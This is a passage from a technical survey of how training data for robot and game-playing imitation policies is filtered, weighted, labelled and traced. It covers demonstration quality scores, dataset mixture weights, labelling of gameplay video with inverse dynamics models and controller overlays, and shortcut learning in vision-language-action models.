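Hejna and colleagues tested DemInf on simulated tasks with 300 demonstrations each, recorded by operators of varying skill. On the can-moving task, policies trained on the filtered data outperformed those trained on all the data by more than 10%. On the nut task, DemInf was the only method tested that did better than training on all the data. Each result came from 600 trials.

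The tests on a physical Franka arm were smaller, with 15 trials per policy, and half of the demonstrations contained deliberate mistakes. Policies trained on the half that DemInf selected did better than policies trained on a random half. For putting a pen in a cup, however, training on all the demonstrations worked slightly better than filtering. Hejna and colleagues suggest that even the poor demonstrations helped the network learn to interpret the images on this harder task.

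A high score means that an episode is predictable, not that it is useful. A robot that pauses for a long time is very predictable, so Hejna and colleagues recommend removing pauses first. They also assume that every demonstration succeeds. If most operators pass an obstacle on the left, the few who pass it on the right may get low scores even though both routes work. When applied to many tasks at once, the method could keep mainly episodes from the easy ones. CUPID and QoQ, covered later, instead estimate how each episode affects a trained policy.

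In the Franka tests, a rival score based on predicted progress towards the goal also did well. Hejna and colleagues attribute this to the deliberately bad demonstrations being much longer than the good ones. A score that partly measures duration can therefore appear to measure quality.

### Testing the scores with planted defects

Bedi (2026), in *What Demonstration Curation Metrics Do to Your Policy*, tested seven quality scores on a simulated task in which a robot arm had to pick up a bowl and carry it to a plate. Of the 80 demonstrations, 16 were clean, and in the other 64 a planted fault made the gripper open during the lift and drop the bowl. For each score, Bedi trained a small policy three times on the 60 highest-ranked demonstrations, with 30 rollouts per policy. Training on all 80 gave 3.3% success, and training on only the 16 clean ones gave 93.3%.

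Bedi measured detection by AUROC (also called AUC), which is how often a clean episode ranks above a defective one. Episode length distorted the initial results. Clean episodes ended after about 325 steps, while defective ones ran to the 500-step limit because the empty arm kept moving. Path length alone therefore separated the two groups perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.000. That score fell to 0.500 when Bedi cut every episode to 324 steps.

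| Score | What ranks highly | AUROC, full length | AUROC, equal length | Task success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | Smooth motion and late release | 1.000 | 0.761 | 91.1% |
| Trajectory alignment | A path like the average clean one | 1.000 | 0.638 | 90.0% |
| Entropy | Little variation in the actions | 0.000 | 0.280 | 77.8% |
| Smoothness | Smooth changes in speed | 0.979 | 0.447 | 63.3% |
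| Nearest neighbours | Similarity to clean episodes | 1.000 | 0.712 | 58.9% |
| Gripper timing | Late release | 0.957 | 0.804 | 13.3% |
| Isolation forest | Actions typical of clean episodes | 1.000 | 0.440 | 3.3% |

After the correction, gripper timing was the best detector of defective episodes, but its policies succeeded in only 13.3% of rollouts, compared with 90.0% for trajectory alignment, a weaker detector. The entropy score ranked defective episodes above clean ones more often than not, yet its policies succeeded in 77.8% of rollouts. The isolation forest's AUROC of 0.440 is below the chance level of 0.5, although Bedi describes it as above chance.

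According to Bedi, gripper timing kept defective episodes with a late release and dropped some clean ones, whereas trajectory alignment removed the most harmful episodes. This is hard to accept as a full explanation because the filtered sets were still mostly defective. Only 16 episodes were clean, so every set of 60 contained at least 44 (73%) that showed the bowl being dropped. The policy trained on the set filtered by trajectory alignment still succeeded 90% of the time, compared with 3.3% for the unfiltered set, which was 80% defective.

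Losing clean episodes does not explain the difference either. Pairing each of the 16 clean episodes with each of the 64 defective ones gives 1,024 pairs, and gripper timing's AUROC of 0.804 means it ranked about 201 of them in the wrong order. If it had dropped five clean episodes, each would have ranked below at least 49 defective ones that it kept, making at least 245 wrong pairs. It therefore dropped at most four, unless many scores were tied. In that case, at least 20% of the episodes it kept were clean, no lower than the share in the original 80, while the trajectory-alignment set was at most 27% clean.

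The average and standard deviation for nearest neighbours fit only one set of results across the three runs: 0, 26 and 27 successes out of 30. For smoothness, the results must have been 6, 25 and 26. This variation suggests another possibility, that a small difference between policies may have decided whether the gripper stayed closed. Bedi attributes the variation to different episodes being selected in each run. But smoothness is a fixed formula, so it should select the same 60 of the 80 episodes every time, and the variation would then come from training. Three runs are too few to rank scoring methods whose results vary this much.

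Several of the scores also relied on information that engineers usually lack. Trajectory alignment, nearest neighbours and the isolation forest used known clean demonstrations as a reference, and Bedi designed the gripper-timing score for this particular fault. An engineer with a clean reference set could simply train on it. In Bedi's setup, training on 47 clean demonstrations gave 90% success over 10 rollouts, about the same as filtering by trajectory alignment.

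The experiment covers only one task and one kind of fault, and its share of bad episodes is far higher than the 20% to 40% that Bedi considers typical of real pipelines. It still supports Bedi's advice to equalise episode lengths before comparing scores and to judge a filter by the policy trained on the data it keeps.

### Learning how much weight each dataset gets

Engineers also have to choose mixture weights for the remaining datasets, often by judgement. Their choices for DROID have differed widely. According to the DemInf paper by Hejna and colleagues, the OpenVLA team sharply reduced DROID's weight after finding that the dataset hurt performance. The Green-VLA team gave it the highest weight of their three single-arm datasets because it was large and varied and its movements were smooth.

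Hejna, Bhateja and colleagues (2024), in *Re-Mix*, proposed learning the weights. One could give more weight to datasets on which the policy has a high loss, but that would favour recordings with random or inconsistent actions, which no policy can predict. Re-Mix therefore compares the policy $\pi_\theta$ with a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ that has already trained on the same datasets:

$$\min_\theta \max_\alpha \sum_{i=1}^{k} \alpha_i \big[\mathcal{L}_{bc}(\pi_\theta, \mathcal{D}_i) - \mathcal{L}_{bc}(\pi_{\text{ref}}, \mathcal{D}_i)\big]$$

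Here $\mathcal{D}_i$ is one of $k$ datasets and $\alpha_i$ is its weight, with the weights summing to 1. The difference in brackets, the excess loss, estimates how much the policy can still improve on that dataset. At each training step, the method raises the weights of datasets with a high excess loss and then updates the policy on the reweighted mixture. This is worst-case optimisation, because the policy trains on the weighting that currently gives it the highest excess loss. The method then trains the final policy using the average weights from the run.

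The method needs losses that are comparable across datasets. In a small test, the researchers mixed real Bridge data with a copy whose actions they had replaced with random noise, and used the simpler method without a reference policy. The noise received 94% of the weight when they scaled the real actions to lie between −1 and 1, but 16% when they gave both sets of actions the same average and spread. They also stop training the reference policy before it overfits, because its loss on a dataset it had memorised would be almost zero.

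The main test of Re-Mix used 11 of the datasets behind the RT-X models. Each policy had 60 trials with two robot arms, ten on each of six tasks. The success rate was 42% with weights proportional to dataset size, 48% with the weights that experts had chosen for RT-X, and 80% with Re-Mix, so the reported gains of 38% and 32% are differences in percentage points. On Bridge alone, with its scenes serving as the datasets, Re-Mix made no notable difference when the policies trained on all the data.

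Some of the improvement may have been luck. Re-Mix raised the share of a small dataset called Toto from 3.4% to 16.3%, probably because Toto's actions have an unusual distribution that is hard to fit. Toto happens to contain pouring motions similar to those needed for flipping a bowl, and success on that task rose from 3 to 9 out of 10. Hejna and colleagues list Re-Mix's tendency to favor datasets with unusual action distributions as a limitation, since the next such dataset may be less useful.

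More recent results suggest a smaller advantage for Re-Mix. *ProMix* (2026) compares several weighting methods on Open X-Embodiment data, including its developers' own version of Re-Mix. The average success rate was 76.2% for ProMix, 74.8% for Re-Mix and 68.4% for uniform mixing. Re-Mix led uniform mixing by 6.4 percentage points, compared with 38 in the original study, although the models and tests differed. The confidence intervals for ProMix and Re-Mix overlap, and the developers consider the two comparable in performance. However, ProMix uses about a tenth as much compute to find the weights. Re-Mix has to train a policy on the full data twice before training the final one.

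The weights may also change during training. Green-VLA starts with every dataset equally likely and moves gradually towards its target weights $w_i$:

$$W_i^{(t)} = \frac{w_i^{\alpha_t}}{\sum_j w_j^{\alpha_t}}$$

In this formula $\alpha_t$ is an exponent that rises from 0 to 1 during training. The developers wanted to prevent the largest datasets from dominating the early updates. For two datasets with target weights of 0.20 and 0.05, the sampling ratio is one to one at the start, two to one when $\alpha_t$ is 0.5, and four to one at the end. An auditor therefore needs the whole schedule as well as the final weights to work out how often the policy was trained on a particular episode.

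## How gameplay video is labelled and filtered

Most gameplay video shows only the screen, so a viewer can see a character jump without knowing which button the player pressed or exactly when. Behaviour cloning needs an action for each moment, so researchers have to recover the missing inputs before they can train on such video. Some infer them from the picture, some read a controller that the player displays on screen, and others work them out from game data available to spectators. All of these methods produce estimates, which the policy learns to reproduce.

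### Inferring inputs from the frames

An inverse dynamics model (IDM) estimates the action at one moment from the frames before and after it. For example, if the view swings to the right in the next frame, the player probably moved the mouse to the right. A policy has a harder task because it has to choose an action without later frames. For a clip of $T$ frames $o_1, \dots, o_T$, the IDM learns $p(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_T)$, while the policy learns $\pi(a_t \mid o_1, \dots, o_t)$.

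In *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022) used this method to train an agent to play Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. They paid contractors to play while a program logged their keyboard and mouse input, and trained an IDM on 1,962 hours of these recordings. The IDM takes in 128 frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and estimates an action for each one. Frames near the end of a clip have few later frames to inform the estimate, so the team moved the window forward 64 frames at a time and kept only the middle 64 estimates. On contractor recordings held out from training, the IDM had a key-press accuracy of 90.6% and an $R^2$ of 0.97 for mouse movements, where 1 means perfect prediction and 0 means no better than always guessing the average.

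The unlabelled video came from web searches such as "minecraft survival for beginners". The team rejected videos whose titles or descriptions mentioned consoles, multiplayer games or time-lapse, which left about 270,000 hours. Five crowd workers sorted 8,800 sample images into three groups: clean survival mode, survival mode with additions such as logos or the player's face, and everything else. A classifier trained on their answers checked three frames per second. The team kept videos in which at least 80% of frames were clean, and extracted the clean stretches lasting five seconds or more. This produced about 70,000 hours of video for the IDM to label, roughly 36 times as much as it had trained on.

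The classifier does not assess skill, so it excludes even an expert's footage if a webcam picture stays on screen. The search terms probably had more effect on the behaviour in the corpus, since many were for beginners' guides and first episodes, which tend to show the opening stages of the game.

Another filter deleted every frame in which the player pressed nothing and left the mouse still. Baker and colleagues added it because early policies did nothing far more often than the contractors, sometimes in over 95% of their actions compared with the contractors' 35%. The all-zero actions in Bridge had a similar effect on OpenVLA. Baker and colleagues later found that deleting only runs of three or more frames without input worked slightly better, but they had already trained their largest models. In the data used to train those models, a player who waits for a furnace to finish therefore appears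 to go straight from one action to the next.

One version of the policy predicted each key separately and often pressed nothing, even though all idle frames had been deleted from its training data. Suppose players in some situation either move forward and attack or move left and drop an item, each half the time. A policy that predicts the four keys separately gives each a probability of 50%, so it presses none of them one time in sixteen. These pauses came from the way the policy represented actions, so an auditor searching the training data for idle episodes behind them would find none.

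### More games and rarer keys

Choi, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *D2E*, trained a model to label video from many games, whereas VPT's labelling model works for one. Fourteen people recorded 335 hours of play in 31 games as training data. The model predicts each key press or mouse movement and its time, using frames up to a tenth of a second ahead. In a test on six familiar games, average keyboard accuracy was 39% without this look-ahead and 73% with it.

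The team used the model to label 1,055 hours of YouTube video from twenty games. They selected long videos and did not filter out menus or map screens, so the corpus keeps parts of play that VPT's frame-by-frame classifier might have removed. A pause appears as a gap between two events rather than a long run of empty actions.

Accuracy falls in unfamiliar games. The text of the D2E paper gives a keyboard accuracy of 63% for the shooter Battlefield 6, but its results table gives 47.75% before the model was trained on that game and 58.55% after. In Ogu and the Secret Forest, a two-dimensional game unlike most of the others, accuracy was 27.80%.

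Mouse movements raise a separate problem because video does not show how sensitive the player's mouse was. With a more sensitive mouse, a smaller hand movement turns the view just as far. In Battlefield 6, the estimated horizontal movements had a scale ratio of 3.13, where 1 is ideal. A short labelled sample brought the ratio down to 1.07, but ordinary web video lacks such a sample.

A single accuracy figure can also hide the failure to detect a rare key. If a player brakes in 5% of frames, a model that never predicts braking is right about the brake 95% of the time. Pillai, Prashnani and colleagues (2026), in *Pixels to Keys*, therefore score each key separately with

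$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ counts the presses that the model finds, $FP$ the presses that it invents and $FN$ the presses that it misses. The model that never predicts braking scores zero.

One study trained small inverse dynamics models (IDMs) to infer presses of five keys from gameplay video, using about 25 minutes of the racing game Trackmania and an hour of the first-person game Cyberpunk 2077. The best Trackmania model had an overall accuracy of 93.8%, with an $F_1$ score of 0.92 for accelerating but only 0.69 for braking. In Cyberpunk 2077, overall accuracy was 91.1%, but the $F_1$ score for moving right was 0.54.

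When a car was stuck against a barrier, the model labelled reversing to the right as driving forward to the left, because the camera moved in a similar way. It also failed to detect braking in mid-air, which has no immediate visible effect. In Cyberpunk 2077, it sometimes labelled walking backwards as walking forwards.

Pillai and colleagues also compared their IDM with ordinary policies trained to play Trackmania. Such policies typically score about 0.9 for accelerating and 0.8 for steering. The IDM scored 0.92 and 0.87, a small advantage for a model that can see what happened next. Pillai and colleagues suspect that the IDM partly learns what players usually do in a scene and relies less on the visible evidence of what this player did. If so, its labels would be least reliable where someone plays unusually, which is often the behaviour an auditor wants to trace. The evidence is weak, because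 each result comes from one training run and the models trained on little data. VPT's IDM trained on thousands of times more recordings.

### Reading the controller on the screen

Some players run software that draws a gamepad in a corner of the video and lights up each button as they press it. Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), in *NitroGen*, collected 71,000 hours of video with these overlays to train an agent on more than 1,000 games. The paper reports 38,739 videos from 818 creators, averaging 1 hour and 50 minutes each. That comes to about 71,000 hours, so the count of 818 creators describes the collection before filtering.

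To find the controller, the software compares 25 frames from each video with about 300 pictures of common gamepads, and accepts a location only if at least 20 points match. A neural network then processes the cropped controller in pairs of consecutive frames, identifies which buttons are down, and places each joystick on an 11 by 11 grid. The software then finds each stick's resting position and rescales the movements so that one at the 99th percentile for that video, close to the largest, counts as a full push. As a result, if a player never pushes the stick more than halfway, the labels will show full pushes.

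Magne and colleagues trained the network on eight million artificial frames, made by drawing controllers with random button states over game images. Because the button states are random, the network cannot learn which buttons players normally press in a scene, so it should not have the bias that Pillai and colleagues suspect in their IDM. Its errors are more likely to come from faint overlays, heavy video compression or unusual controller designs.

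The team tested the method on new recordings from six games, for which they had logged the true inputs. Across the most popular controller families, average button accuracy was 0.96 per frame and the average $R^2$ for joystick positions was 0.84. This $R^2$ means the typical error is about 40% of the stick's normal variation, since $\sqrt{1-0.84}=0.4$. The paper reports button accuracy by controller family but not by individual button, so predictions for a rarely used button could be much less accurate than the average.

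Even when an overlay is read perfectly, its labels can be misleading, because the overlay software adds small delays and players can reassign their buttons. If one player has moved "jump" to a shoulder button, the label correctly records a shoulder button, but the same label can mean a different action in another player's video.

Policies trained on all 71,000 hours pressed nothing too often, as VPT's had. Magne and colleagues therefore kept only segments in which at least half of the time steps contained a button press or joystick movement. This left 40,000 hours, about 55% of the data. VPT's filter removes idle frames and keeps the actions around them, whereas this one discards the whole segment. If a player watched an enemy for six seconds, then dodged and struck for four, the filter would drop all ten seconds, including the well-timed strike. It would keep a segment of a player running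 in circles, because holding the stick counts as input. Games that call for long thought and a few button presses probably lose more data than action games do.

The corpus was already likely to favour action games, because it includes only people who play with a gamepad and choose to show it in an on-screen overlay. Action role-playing games account for 34.9% of the filtered hours. Fifteen games have more than 1,000 hours each, and together they make up at least 37.5% of the total. Overlays first became popular among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, and later spread to casual players. The team searched for a range of skill levels, but the paper does not report the resulting mix of skill levels.

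### Reconstructing actions from game data

For *Counter-Strike Deathmatch with Large-Scale Behavioural Cloning*, Pearce and Zhu (2021) joined public matches of the shooter Counter-Strike: Global Offensive as spectators. They recorded 95 hours of play, or 5.5 million frames, together with the watched player's position, speed, view direction and ammunition. They wrote rules to infer the player's actions from changes in these values.

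Some rules were simple, such as inferring that the player had fired if the ammunition count dropped between two frames. Movement keys were harder to infer, because a player slows down after releasing a key but also after switching to a heavy weapon, hitting an obstacle or taking damage. The delay between an action and its appearance in the data also varied. Pearce and Zhu adjusted the rules until they worked in most of the situations they tested, but they give no error rate.

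Pearce and Zhu's recording script followed whichever player was doing best at the time. The corpus contains 26,516 kills and 16,324 deaths, or about 1.6 kills per death. Across all players in a match the ratio should be close to 1, because one player's kill is normally another's death, so the selection did favour skilled players. Pearce and Zhu also removed periods when the player stood still, which probably discarded much of the time snipers spend waiting. Players held sniper rifles in about 20% of the data.

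More skilled or more active play did not always make better training data. An agent trained only on play with two similar rifles, 40% of the corpus, made 2.16 kills per minute against medium-difficulty opponents, compared with 1.61 for an agent trained on the full corpus. Pearce and Zhu attribute this to weapons requiring different styles of play. Using fewer sequences without a kill raised the rate from 1.68 to 2.03 for an agent trained on one rifle, but the two-rifle agent's rate went from 2.16 to 2.01, a change within the measurement error.

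Several of the agent's habits resemble those of the recorded players. It pauses halfway through a turn, as a person does when the mouse reaches the edge of the pad, and it sometimes shoots at chickens. It also rarely reacts to the red marks that indicate damage, which are missing from the recordings because the game does not show them to spectators. The recordings plausibly explain all three habits, but Pearce and Zhu did not test this by removing the relevant ones.

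The evidence about the agent's routes is stronger. After further training on 3.3 hours of play by one strong player, the agent spent its time in different parts of the map. A measure of the distance between its routes and that player's fell from 0.533 to 0.349, while its distance from the original corpus rose from 0.447 to 0.941. This change links the routes to the added dataset as a whole, but not to particular episodes.

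### How label errors enter the policy

Behaviour cloning treats estimated actions as real ones, so the policy learns from wrong labels as well as right ones. The effect depends on the kind of error. Suppose a player holds a button in 1% of frames, and the labelling model mislabels 4% of frames at random, whether or not the button is held. The labels then show the button held in about 4.9% of frames ($0.01 \times 0.96 + 0.99 \times 0.04$). A policy that samples from the action probabilities it has learned would press the button nearly five times as often as the player did, but one that always chooses the most likely action would usually ignore these errors.

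Choosing the most likely action does not help when the labelling model consistently makes the same mistake. If it labels most stuck cars as driving forward, driving forward becomes the most likely action for a stuck car. If the labels have a constant delay, the policy learns to act late.

Baker and colleagues measured how much label quality mattered by training IDMs on different amounts of contractor play. Each IDM labelled the same roughly 3,000 hours of video, and the team trained a new policy on each set of labels. The policies crafted nothing unless the IDM had at least 10 hours of training data. Crafting increased quickly up to about 100 hours of IDM training data and then levelled off. The policy could therefore tolerate some label errors on these common tasks, but counts of crafted items might not reveal errors on a rarely used key.

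Choi and colleagues tested their game data as a starting point for training robot policies. In the simulated manipulation tasks of the LIBERO benchmark, the success rate was 96.6% after pretraining on human recordings alone and 92.2% when they added the labelled YouTube video. In simulated navigation, adding the video raised success from 75.3% to 83.3%. Choi and colleagues suggest that manipulation depends more on precise human examples. Label errors could also explain the drop, but the video added different players and changed the balance of games, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of label errors.

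### Tracing in two steps

When an IDM supplies the labels, a behaviour can originate in a video or in the recordings that trained the labelling model. Let $V$ be the videos and $C$ the recordings with known inputs. Write $f(V, C)$ for the strength of some behaviour in the policy that results from training an IDM on $C$, labelling $V$ with it and training on the labels. Removing one video $v$ or one recording $c$ gives two different effects:

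$$\Delta(v) = f(V\setminus\{v\},\, C) - f(V, C)$$

$$\Delta(c) = f(V,\, C\setminus\{c\}) - f(V, C)$$

Suppose a racing agent keeps accelerating when it is stuck against a barrier. An attribution method identifies a training video of a stuck car, labelled "forward" and "left". The auditor watches the video and sees the car reversing to the right. The video is a good demonstration with a wrong label. Deleting it would help little if the IDM had made the same mistake in hundreds of other videos. The auditor also has to examine the IDM's training data, which may contain hardly any examples of reversing away from a barrier. Adding some, retraining the IDM and relabelling the videos could correct all the labels at once.

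A method that compares the policy only with its own training episodes cannot carry out the second step, because the recordings in $C$ never appear in the policy's loss. Measuring $\Delta(c)$ directly also takes a lot of compute. For VPT, it would require retraining the IDM for four days on 32 A100 processors, relabelling 70,000 hours of video and training the policy for about nine days on 720 V100 processors.

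The second step leads somewhere different for each corpus, and outsiders cannot always follow it:

| Corpus | Source of the labels | Where to investigate a wrong label | Released material |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT | Minecraft IDM | Contractor recordings | Contractor recordings, model weights and game environment |
| D2E | IDM for many games | Human recordings from many games | Human recordings, labelled YouTube data and model weights |
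| NitroGen | Overlay reader | Artificial frames and controller pictures | Labelled dataset, test suite and model weights |
| Counter-Strike | Hand-written rules | The rules themselves | Code, model and datasets |

VPT's list of released material does not include the web videos, so an outsider could study the IDM's training data but not look up the video behind a particular behaviour. The Counter-Strike corpus is easier to check because its labels come from a published script. For any of these corpora, a useful provenance record would list the source video and time span of each segment, the version of the labelling model or script, and the model's confidence in each label.

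### Sources, licences and creators

Magne and colleagues document the size of the NitroGen collection, the number of creators, the distribution of games and the steps of the labelling process. They describe the source videos as publicly available, which means that anyone can watch them but does not establish the terms for reuse. Neither the paper nor NVIDIA's *NitroGen* project page gives the videos' licences, lists the creators, mentions asking for their consent or describes a procedure for withdrawing a video. Some of this information may accompany the dataset files, and a datasheet would have a place for all of it.

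The other projects handled permission differently. Choi and colleagues chose YouTube videos with permissive licences. Pearce and Zhu removed players' names from their data and got approval from Valve, the game's developer, to share it for research. They mention no contact with the players they recorded. Baker and colleagues told their contractors that the recordings would train AI models, paid them $20 an hour and gave them random names such as "grumpy-amethyst-chipmunk". They also used 70,000 hours of web video, which players had uploaded for other reasons.

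Gameplay video can also show the names and comments of viewers who had no part in making it. Magne and colleagues note that livestream chats appear in some NitroGen frames. Masking the controller does not remove these chats.

If a creator asked NitroGen's maintainers to remove their work, the request could affect a lot of data, since the raw collection averages 47 videos and 87 hours per creator. The maintainers would need to know which segments came from that creator. They would also have to check the overlay reader that produced the labels, because its artificial training images used frames from the NitroGen training set as backgrounds. Deleting the creator's videos from the policy's corpus could leave their footage in those images.

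## How the make-up of a corpus teaches the wrong cue

A policy can learn a bad habit from a corpus in which every episode is correct. Suppose one laboratory records only cup tasks, always on a white table, and another records only drawer tasks, always on a black one. The colour of the table then predicts the right action as well as the instruction does. Researchers call such a cue a shortcut because it predicts the right action in the training data without determining it.

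In *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025) used a simulator to test three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment. The instruction was "put the spoon on the towel", a task from the Bridge dataset. All three policies consistently went to pick up a coke can instead, a task that occurs only in the RT-1 dataset.

### Two laboratories, two tables and two tasks

Let each of the two laboratories record 100 episodes, so that table colour predicts the task every time. Each laboratory then adds $k$ crossed episodes, which show the other laboratory's task on its own table. The crossed share on each table is $p = k/(100+k)$, and the mutual information between colour and task, in bits, is

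$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

One bit is enough to settle a choice between two equally likely tasks.

| Crossed episodes per laboratory | Correct guesses from colour alone | Mutual information (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 1.00 |
| 10 | 91% | 0.56 |
| 25 | 80% | 0.28 |
| 100 | 50% | 0 |

Ten crossed episodes per laboratory remove almost half of the information that table colour gives about the task, although colour still predicts the task 91% of the time. Without these episodes, a policy that looks only at table colour can reach the same loss as one that follows the instruction, but with them it gets 20 of the 220 episodes wrong, so its loss is higher. A policy may still learn to use colour first, because colour works for the other 200. Mixture weights that sample the crossed episodes less often weaken their effect.

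The policy learned this shortcut because the crossed episodes were missing. No single one of the original 200 episodes causes it, because they are redundant, and a method that ranks existing episodes cannot rank missing ones.

### Measuring diversity and fragmentation

Xing and colleagues measure how varied the episodes are within each sub-dataset (diversity) and how far apart the sub-datasets are (disparity). A corpus is fragmented when disparity is high relative to diversity, so that the sub-datasets form isolated clusters.

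To compare scenes, they use two pretrained vision networks to turn the first image of each episode into a list of numbers, which they scale to length 1. For a sub-dataset $D_i$, and for a corpus of $m$ sub-datasets, the scores are

$$S_{\text{diversity}} = \frac{1}{\mathbb{E}_{x,y\sim D_i}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]} \qquad S_{\text{disparity}} = \frac{m(m-1)}{\sum_{i\neq j}\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_i,\,y\sim D_j}\big[e^{-t\|x-y\|^2}\big]}$$

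Here $x$ and $y$ represent two randomly chosen episodes. The exponential is close to 1 for near-identical images and close to 0 for very different ones, and $t$ sets how close two images must be to count as similar.

The researchers scored 27 sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment that several well-known policies were pretrained on. Visual diversity was far lower than in image collections such as ImageNet. Even DROID, designed for variety, scored several orders of magnitude lower. However, the exponential in the score inflates such ratios. At $t = 20$, the setting used here, doubling the squared distance between every pair of images from 0.5 to 1 would multiply the score by about 22,000.

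The sub-datasets also shared few tasks. Only 165 of 182,158 tasks appeared in more than one sub-dataset, and only 3.7% of sub-dataset pairs had any task in common. These counts depend on whether "pick up the cup" and "lift the mug" are treated as the same task. The instructions in different sub-datasets were closer together than the images, by the same kind of distance measure.

Some sub-datasets are themselves fragmented. In Language Table, occasional lighting changes split the images into clusters, but lighting does not predict the task. In Berkeley AutoLab UR5, the background changed as people moved about, and the tasks changed over the same period, so the background became linked to the task. CMU Stretch consists of separate scenes, each with its own tasks.

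### Why pooling creates correlations

The theory in the study divides each episode into task-relevant factors $u$, such as the instruction and the object's position, and task-irrelevant factors $v$, such as the camera angle. It assumes that $u$ and $v$ are independent within each sub-dataset. Pooling can still correlate them, as it does for the two laboratories, where colour never varies within either one. The measure of correlation is normalised mutual information:

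$$\bar I(u,v) = \frac{2\,I(u,v)}{H(u)+H(v)}$$

For two equally weighted sub-datasets with no values in common, Xing and colleagues prove that

$$\bar I = \frac{4}{C_{\text{diversity}}+4}$$

where $C_{\text{diversity}}$ is the sum of the entropies of $u$ and $v$ within both sub-datasets. In the original example nothing varies within a laboratory, so the sum is 0 and $\bar I$ is 1. If each laboratory instead used four tasks and four table colours of its own, in equal shares, each entropy would be 2 bits, the sum would be 8, and $\bar I$ would fall to 1/3.

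The unnormalised information stays at exactly one bit, because colour still identifies the laboratory with certainty and so narrows eight tasks to four. Diversity within each laboratory makes that bit less useful, since a guess at the task from colour is now right only 25% of the time, but colour and task remain correlated.

A second result gives an upper limit on $\bar I$ when the sub-datasets share values, but the limit does not hold in general. It falls as the overlap grows and reaches zero when the sub-datasets share every value. Suppose 90% of one laboratory's episodes show the cup task and, independently, 90% use the white table, while at the other laboratory both figures are 10%. The two laboratories share both tasks and both colours, so the formula gives a limit of zero. Yet in the pooled data, colour still predicts the task 82% of the time, and the mutual information is 0.32 bits.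 Overlap removes the correlation completely only if the laboratories also use the tasks, or the colours, in the same proportions.

Xing and colleagues also suggest why policies rely more on visual cues than on instructions. In a simple linear model, the first training update gives more weight to a factor if the sub-datasets are far apart on it. The sub-datasets of Open X-Embodiment are further apart in their images than in their instructions, so the image would get more weight. The calculation covers only the start of training in a linear model, so it is suggestive at best for a large network.

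### Controlled tests in simulation and on a robot

The simulation tests used LIBERO tasks in which an arm puts a bowl on a plate. One half of each training set paired a range of camera angles with certain bowl positions and their instructions, and the other half paired different angles with different positions. The researchers then swapped the pairings and tested three policies: a diffusion policy, a small VLA called MiniVLA, and a fine-tuned $\pi_0$.

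Widening the range of angles within each half, or moving the two ranges closer together, raised all three policies from zero success on the swapped pairings to some success. Adding bowl positions helped the VLAs but did not reduce the diffusion policy's reliance on the shortcut, probably because that policy receives no instruction. Because the researchers chose angles near the point where behaviour changed, the tests establish the direction of the effect but not its size in an ordinary corpus.

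Extra variety also did harm in one test. MiniVLA's success on new pairings of task and viewpoint fell to zero when the number of viewpoints increased from 2 to 10 and each task had its own viewpoint, so that each viewpoint identified a single task.

In a test on a physical arm, the team fine-tuned $\pi_0$ on 20 demonstrations of putting a tissue bag on a plate, filmed by a left-hand camera, and 20 with a snack bag, filmed by a right-hand camera. Both bags were on the table every time. The team then swapped the cameras. People scored each trial from video, giving 1 for a clear shortcut, 0.5 for mixed behaviour and 0 for an attempt at the right task.

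| Training data | Average shortcut score | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Two original sets | 0.60 | 20% |
| Plus a third object, filmed by both cameras | 0 | 75% |
| Plus artificial images from the other camera's position | 0.15 | 55% |

With the third object added, each camera filmed two tasks, so the view alone no longer determined the task. The missing combinations were still absent, because the snack bag was never the target in the left-hand view. The extra demonstrations also gave the policy more movements to learn from, which may explain part of the improvement. The results with artificial images avoid this problem, since those images added no new movements. All these rates are rough because each condition had only ten trials.

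### When the image already reveals the task

An instruction stays the same throughout an episode, so one sentence may accompany hundreds of frames. Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing to Act, Prompting to Specify*, argue that this imbalance leads policies to neglect language. For an image $v$, an instruction $\ell$ and an action $a$,

$$H(a\mid v) - H(a\mid v,\ell) = I(a;\ell\mid v) \le H(\ell\mid v)$$

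The left side of the inequality is how much the lowest achievable loss rises when a policy ignores the instruction. The right side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains after seeing the image. If a visible drawer nearly always comes with the instruction "open the drawer", the right side is close to zero and a vision-only policy can fit the data almost perfectly. The inequality proves that ignoring the instruction then raises the lowest achievable loss only slightly, but not that training will produce a policy that ignores it.

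Xu and colleagues estimated $H(\ell\mid v)$, the entropy of the instruction given the image, with a classifier that predicts the instruction from a randomly chosen frame. Their estimates were $1.6\times10^{-9}$ for a LIBERO suite with ten instructions and 0.072 for their own simulated pick-and-place data with 75. Even 0.072 is small, since 75 equally common instructions would have an entropy of about 4.3 nats. Using random frames probably lowers the estimate, because a frame from the middle of an episode often shows the gripper already holding the target object.

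The number of frames per instruction cannot be the whole explanation. In *LangForce*, Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained the same kind of VLA on LIBERO with and without instructions. In three of the suites, each scene goes with one task, whereas in LIBERO-Goal ten tasks share a scene. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) trained policies with instructions and removed the text during testing. The table gives success rates from both studies, with Lian and colleagues' results in the first two columns of figures.

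| LIBERO suite | Trained with text | Trained without text | OpenVLA-OFT, text removed | $\pi_{0.5}$, text removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% | 83.2% | 68.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% | 98.2% | 56.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% | 85.0% | 71.6% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% | 10.0% | 10.2% |

On LIBERO-Goal, the policies without text did about as well as choosing one of the ten tasks at random. The policy trained without text succeeded on the other suites, which shows that they permit the shortcut. The last two columns show that policies trained with instructions can also rely on it, but to different degrees. Without text, $\pi_0$ averaged only 18.5% across the four suites.

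Fang and colleagues also gave the policies new instructions in familiar scenes. $\pi_{0.5}$, the successor to $\pi_0$, completed the new task in 13.2% of trials and the old training task in 60.9%. In one group of scenes, removing the object from the old task raised the average success rate of three policies from 20% to 40%. The remaining failures suggest that some of the new tasks were difficult in themselves.

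Real robot data may be less extreme. When Lian and colleagues trained on Bridge and RT-1 data, the loss was 0.13 without instructions and 0.08 with them. The first loss is over 60% higher, so the instructions carried useful information, although the researchers call the two losses comparable.

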